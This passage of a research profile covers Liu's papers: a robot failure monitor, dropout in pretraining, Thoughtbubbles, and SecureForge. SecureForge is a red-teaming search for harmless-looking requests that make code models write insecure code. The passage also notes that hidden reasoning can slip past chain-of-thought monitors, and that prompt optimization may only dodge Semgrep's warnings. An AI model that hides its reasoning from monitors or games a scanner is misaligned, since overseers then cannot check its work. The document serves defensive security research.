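Liu is third author of a March 2026 paper about detecting failures while a machine is running. Ward and colleagues trained a model to predict what a two-armed robot's cameras and joint sensors would register next, using only recordings of successful runs. When the robot does something unfamiliar, the model becomes less certain of its predictions, and high uncertainty triggers a warning. In the main test, a remotely operated robot plugged in cables at a data center, and the usual failure was a dropped cable. The monitor caught 95.1%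 of failures, compared with 91.3% for the best rival method, which had about 20 times as many trainable parameters. But the test had only nine failures and seven successful runs, and the percentages are averages over 32 ways of choosing the runs that set the warning threshold. Each failure accounts for about 11 percentage points, so the 3.8-point lead is equivalent to about a third of one failure. The monitor also raised false alarms in about 12% of the successful runs, and Ward and colleagues warn that harmless changes, such as a different background color, could set it off.

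## Work with Christopher Manning on model training and secure code

With Manning, Liu moved from testing finished models to studying how developers train them. Their first joint paper, written with John Bauer of Stanford, is about dropout, which sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. The network cannot come to depend on any single value, because it may be missing at the next step. This helps prevent overfitting, in which a network memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones.

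Memorizing helps a network most when it sees the same examples many times. Developers now usually pretrain large language models in a single pass over the data, called an "epoch", so nearly every sentence is new to the model. This leaves little overfitting for dropout to prevent, but dropout still disrupts learning. Developers of large models had already stopped using it, but according to Liu and colleagues, nobody had tested that choice thoroughly.

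They pretrained BERT and two sizes of Pythia (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) for one epoch with different amounts of dropout. BERT learns by filling in words missing from a sentence, and Pythia by predicting the next token. Models trained without dropout were better at predicting text, judging grammar, answering questions about a passage and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. "Early dropout", which developers apply only at the start of training, also did worse than no dropout. The paper plots its scores without printing the values, so it is clearer which models did better than by how much.

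Liu and colleagues also tested how easily a developer could edit the models after training, for example to correct an outdated fact without retraining. MEND, which uses a small extra network to turn a correction into a change to the model's parameters, worked better on models trained without dropout. ReFT, which leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the model's internal values as it runs, worked equally well with or without dropout. One possible explanation is that dropout leads a network to store the same fact in several places, all of which a parameter edit must change.

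The authors recommend dropping dropout for single-epoch pretraining. A developer who has little data and repeats it many times may still need it.

### Thoughtbubbles: extra computation inside the network

Liu wrote Thoughtbubbles (October 2025) with Shikhar Murty, Manning and Róbert Csordás. All four list Stanford as their affiliation, though according to footnotes Murty had since moved to Google DeepMind and Csordás to OpenAI. A revised version appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

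In a standard language model, each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that the network's layers update in turn. Every token gets the same number of updates, whether easy or hard to predict. A model can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps before its answer (chain of thought), but it has to write them one token at a time, and developers usually teach this after pretraining. Thoughtbubbles instead copies some internal states, and the network works on all the copies in parallel.

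In the experiments, the network copies states just before layers 3, 7 and 11. At each point it gives every state a "keep" score and a "fork" score between 0 and 1, and multiplies both by the state's running score from earlier layers. It ranks the results and keeps the top states, up to a budget of two or four times the number of tokens in the input. Suppose there is room for one more copy. A state with a running score of 0.8 and a fork score of 0.5 gets 0.40, and a state with a running score of 0.5 and a fork score of 0.9 gets 0.45, so the network copies the second. It can delete copies at later layers, but it always keeps each token's original state. At the end, every surviving copy makes its own prediction, and the model averages each token's predictions, weighted by the copies' scores.

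The network is trained only to predict the next token, as in ordinary pretraining, without labels for which tokens are hard. The ranking alone would provide little training signal, because a state either makes the cut or does not. The running score therefore also controls how much each layer changes a state and how much the state influences others. If giving a state more influence improves the prediction, training raises its score, which also makes the network more likely to copy that state. When Liu and colleagues stopped the scores from affecting how states influence one another in a 150-million-parameter model, its perplexity rose from about 24 to 49.

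The original experiments compared Thoughtbubbles with two alternatives. The first was a standard model with the same number of parameters that did less computation. The second made five copies of every token's state from the start, which took roughly as much computation as Thoughtbubbles with its larger budget. The table gives perplexities on web text after training on 2.5 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Standard model | Five copies of every state | Thoughtbubbles, larger budget |
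|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 24.51 | 24.40 | 23.19 |
| 319 million | 21.56 | 21.28 | 20.23 |
| 772 million | 21.22 | 20.90 | 19.74 |

Copying every state helped only slightly, so most of the gain came from choosing which states to copy. On a test of predicting a passage's last word from details much earlier in the text, the largest Thoughtbubbles model scored 29.4%, compared with 23.9% for the standard model. Results on grammar were mixed. After training on academic papers, a Thoughtbubbles model of the same size scored 67.4%, below the standard model's 69.8%.

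Liu and colleagues emphasize that their 319-million-parameter model beat the standard model with 772 million. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the larger standard model was barely better than the smaller standard model. The larger one was trained on only about three tokens per parameter, probably too few to benefit from its size.

The revised version extends the tests to 1.9 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues report that, with half the training text, Thoughtbubbles beat both kinds of alternative and had competitive results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Because of the copying, one training step on eight sequences at the largest size took 327 milliseconds, about 40% longer than the 234 milliseconds for a standard model. If half the steps are enough, total training time would still fall by about 30%.

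The trained models used more computation where the next token was uncertain, but less where it was most uncertain. Liu and his coauthors suggest that extra computation helps when the model is choosing among a few options. Uncertainty is often greatest at the edge of a clause, where almost anything could follow and more computation will not settle which token comes next.

The safety objection to such designs is that unwritten reasoning is harder to check, because the monitors described in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) work by reading the reasoning a model writes out. The Thoughtbubbles paper does not answer this objection, and its impact statement highlights no specific consequences. No available source gives Liu's view. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that researchers have had some success reading hidden reasoning from the internal states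 of other designs.

### SecureForge: finding requests that lead to insecure code

Liu worked with both Manning and Kochenderfer on SecureForge (May 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named another co-author, Lisa Einstein, as its first chief AI officer. She holds master's degrees in computer science and cyber policy and advises research at SISL, according to the French-American Foundation. Three more co-authors, Diyi Yang, John Yang and Joachim Baumann, had helped build the collection of real coding sessions that the paper uses in its final test. SISL developed the software as part of ASTRA-RL, with support from Schmidt Sciences.

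SecureForge addresses harmless programming requests that result in working code with a security hole. Suppose someone wants a function that looks up a user by name in a database. An insecure version pastes the name directly into a database command. An attacker can then type a command in place of a name, and the database will run it. This flaw, called SQL injection, is easy to miss because the program works with ordinary names.

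Einstein and colleagues started from the 25 most important entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software flaws. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, turned them into realistic coding requests and removed any mention of the flaw. The model under test wrote Python programs to fulfil these requests. GPT-5.4 also wrote tests of whether each program did its job, and Semgrep, a static analyser that examines code without running it, checked for security flaws.

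The researchers kept requests that had produced insecure code. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that they kept 500, 20 for each type of flaw, and set half aside for evaluation. Harmless-looking requests produced flaws more often than requests written directly from the catalogue's descriptions. The researchers suggest that safety training has done more to stop malicious requests than to prevent accidents.

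### The sampling rule

The other 250 requests were too few to represent the many ways a programmer might run into the same flaws, so SecureForge uses a language model to rewrite each one as a different task that needs the same techniques and software libraries. The model under test writes several programs for each new request, and the share with flaws is an estimate of how likely the model is to fail on that request.

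SecureForge then decides whether to move to the new request or stay with the old one. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings rule, a standard method for drawing varied samples while favoring some over others:

probability of moving = min(1, [f(new) × p(new) × g(old | new)] / [f(old) × p(old) × g(new | old)])

Here f is a request's failure probability and p is how likely the request is to occur. The term g(new | old) is the chance that the rewriting model turns the old request into the new one. SecureForge assumes that all fluent requests are equally likely, so p cancels. If rewriting is also equally likely in both directions, g cancels too, leaving

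probability of moving = min(1, f(new) / f(old))

If the old request fails 20% of the time and the new one 10%, SecureForge moves to the new one with probability 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. It always accepts the reverse move. Over a long run, it visits the first request twice as often as the second.

Accepting some requests that are less likely to cause flaws keeps the search from getting stuck on variations of a few that cause them very often. In the researchers' comparison, this method was up to twice as successful as rephrasing the original requests at finding new ones that led to flaws. Individual decisions to accept or reject a request are noisy, however, because each failure probability is estimated from a small number of programs. An example in the toolkit's documentation sets a variance limit of 0.015, which allows a standard deviation of about 0.12, more than the difference between failure probabilities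 of 0.1 and 0.2.

This process expanded the 250 requests to about 80,000, according to *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*. SecureForge uses these requests to improve the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's request. An optimization program called GEPA tries a system prompt on a batch of requests, and Semgrep reports flawed lines in the resulting code. GPT-5.4 then uses these reports to propose better instructions, and the cycle repeats until the prompt stops improving.

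### How much the system prompts help

Even when Einstein and colleagues told models to write secure production code and listed the relevant flaws to avoid, Semgrep detected flaws in an average of 23% of the programs. The share of programs that had a flaw but still passed the functional tests was 12.7%, although the paper elsewhere gives it as more than 13%. These programs are the most worrying because a programmer who runs the tests won't see the flaw.

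*Custom Prompts for Safer Code* reports results only for programs that passed their tests, so its percentages are higher than the 12.7% figure, which is a share of all programs. The average covers ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and several smaller open ones.

| Model | Flawed when told to write secure code | Flawed with SecureForge's prompt | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 20.1% | 11.8% | 41% |
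| GPT-5.4 | 15.8% | 10.1% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 21.4% | 12.4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.1% | 15.6% | 29% |

The paper's main result is a reduction of up to 48%, with about the same share of programs passing their tests. That figure probably overstates the method's effect somewhat, because the chart behind it compares requests that the search had already found to cause flaws with new scenarios after optimization. Requests chosen for their bad results tend to produce slightly better ones the next time even if nothing else changes. The comparison with explicit security instructions is fairer because both conditions use the same scenarios, and it still shows a large improvement.

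The improvement covered almost every type of flaw except code injection, where an attacker gets a program to run the attacker's own code, and missing authentication, where a program doesn't check who is using it. Einstein and colleagues suspect that authentication depends on design decisions about a whole system, which a single file of code may not capture.

A programmer could also scan each program with Semgrep and ask the model to fix the flaws Semgrep finds. The researchers tried this with up to 36 attempts per request. A few attempts with SecureForge's prompt left fewer flawed programs than 30 attempts with the other prompts, so the prompt would still save many attempts for a team that already scans its code.

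For a more realistic test, the researchers took 203 Python tasks from real sessions between programmers and coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 condensed each session into one self-contained request, and the researchers checked these requests by hand. SecureForge had used none of them during optimization, but its prompts still improved both security and test results, most clearly for the strongest GPT models. In 22 of the 203 tasks (11%), the code changes made in the original sessions had added at least one flaw that the scanner could detect. Across all the tasks, those changes added 53 flaws and removed 21.

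### What the tests leave out

In all the experiments, the model writes Python in a single reply to a single request. Real coding agents work over many turns, run their own code and revise it. Python prevents some memory errors common in languages such as C, so Einstein and colleagues describe their flaw rates as a lower bound. That is reasonable for memory errors, but they did not measure how often the same models make other mistakes in other languages. A prompt written for one model may not help another, so developers have to repeat the process for each model they use. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code* also notes that the tests did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5.

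The reliance on Semgrep is a bigger concern. Semgrep can miss flaws it has no rule for and flag safe code. SecureForge uses it both to improve the prompts and to score them, so, as with ASTPrompter's safety classifier, some of the gain may come from code that avoids Semgrep's warnings without being more secure. The released software also supports CodeQL, another static analyser, so researchers could optimize with one tool and score with the other. Human security reviewers would be a stronger check, particularly for design mistakes that neither tool can recognize.

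The paper gives an average cost of $150 to produce a system prompt, based on 50 million tokens at $15 per million, but those figures come to $750. The total would be $150 for 10 million tokens at that price, or for 50 million tokens at $3 per million. Even $750 is a small one-time cost for a company with many programmers.

Unlike ASTPrompter, which rewards likely text, SecureForge treats every fluent request as equally likely. Suppose programmers make the request with a failure probability of 0.1 ten times as often as the one with 0.2. The more common request would then produce five times as many insecure programs. With those frequencies, the full rule would give a ratio of (0.1 × 10) / (0.2 × 1) = 5, so SecureForge would always move to the more common request, which it now does only half the time.

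The simpler assumption of equal probabilities lets SecureForge work with only ordinary access to a model through its developer interface, while ASTPrompter needs the probabilities that the model assigns to a prompt. Records of real coding sessions, like those behind the 203 tasks, would show more directly what programmers ask for, and SecureForge could use the frequencies of those requests instead of equal probabilities.
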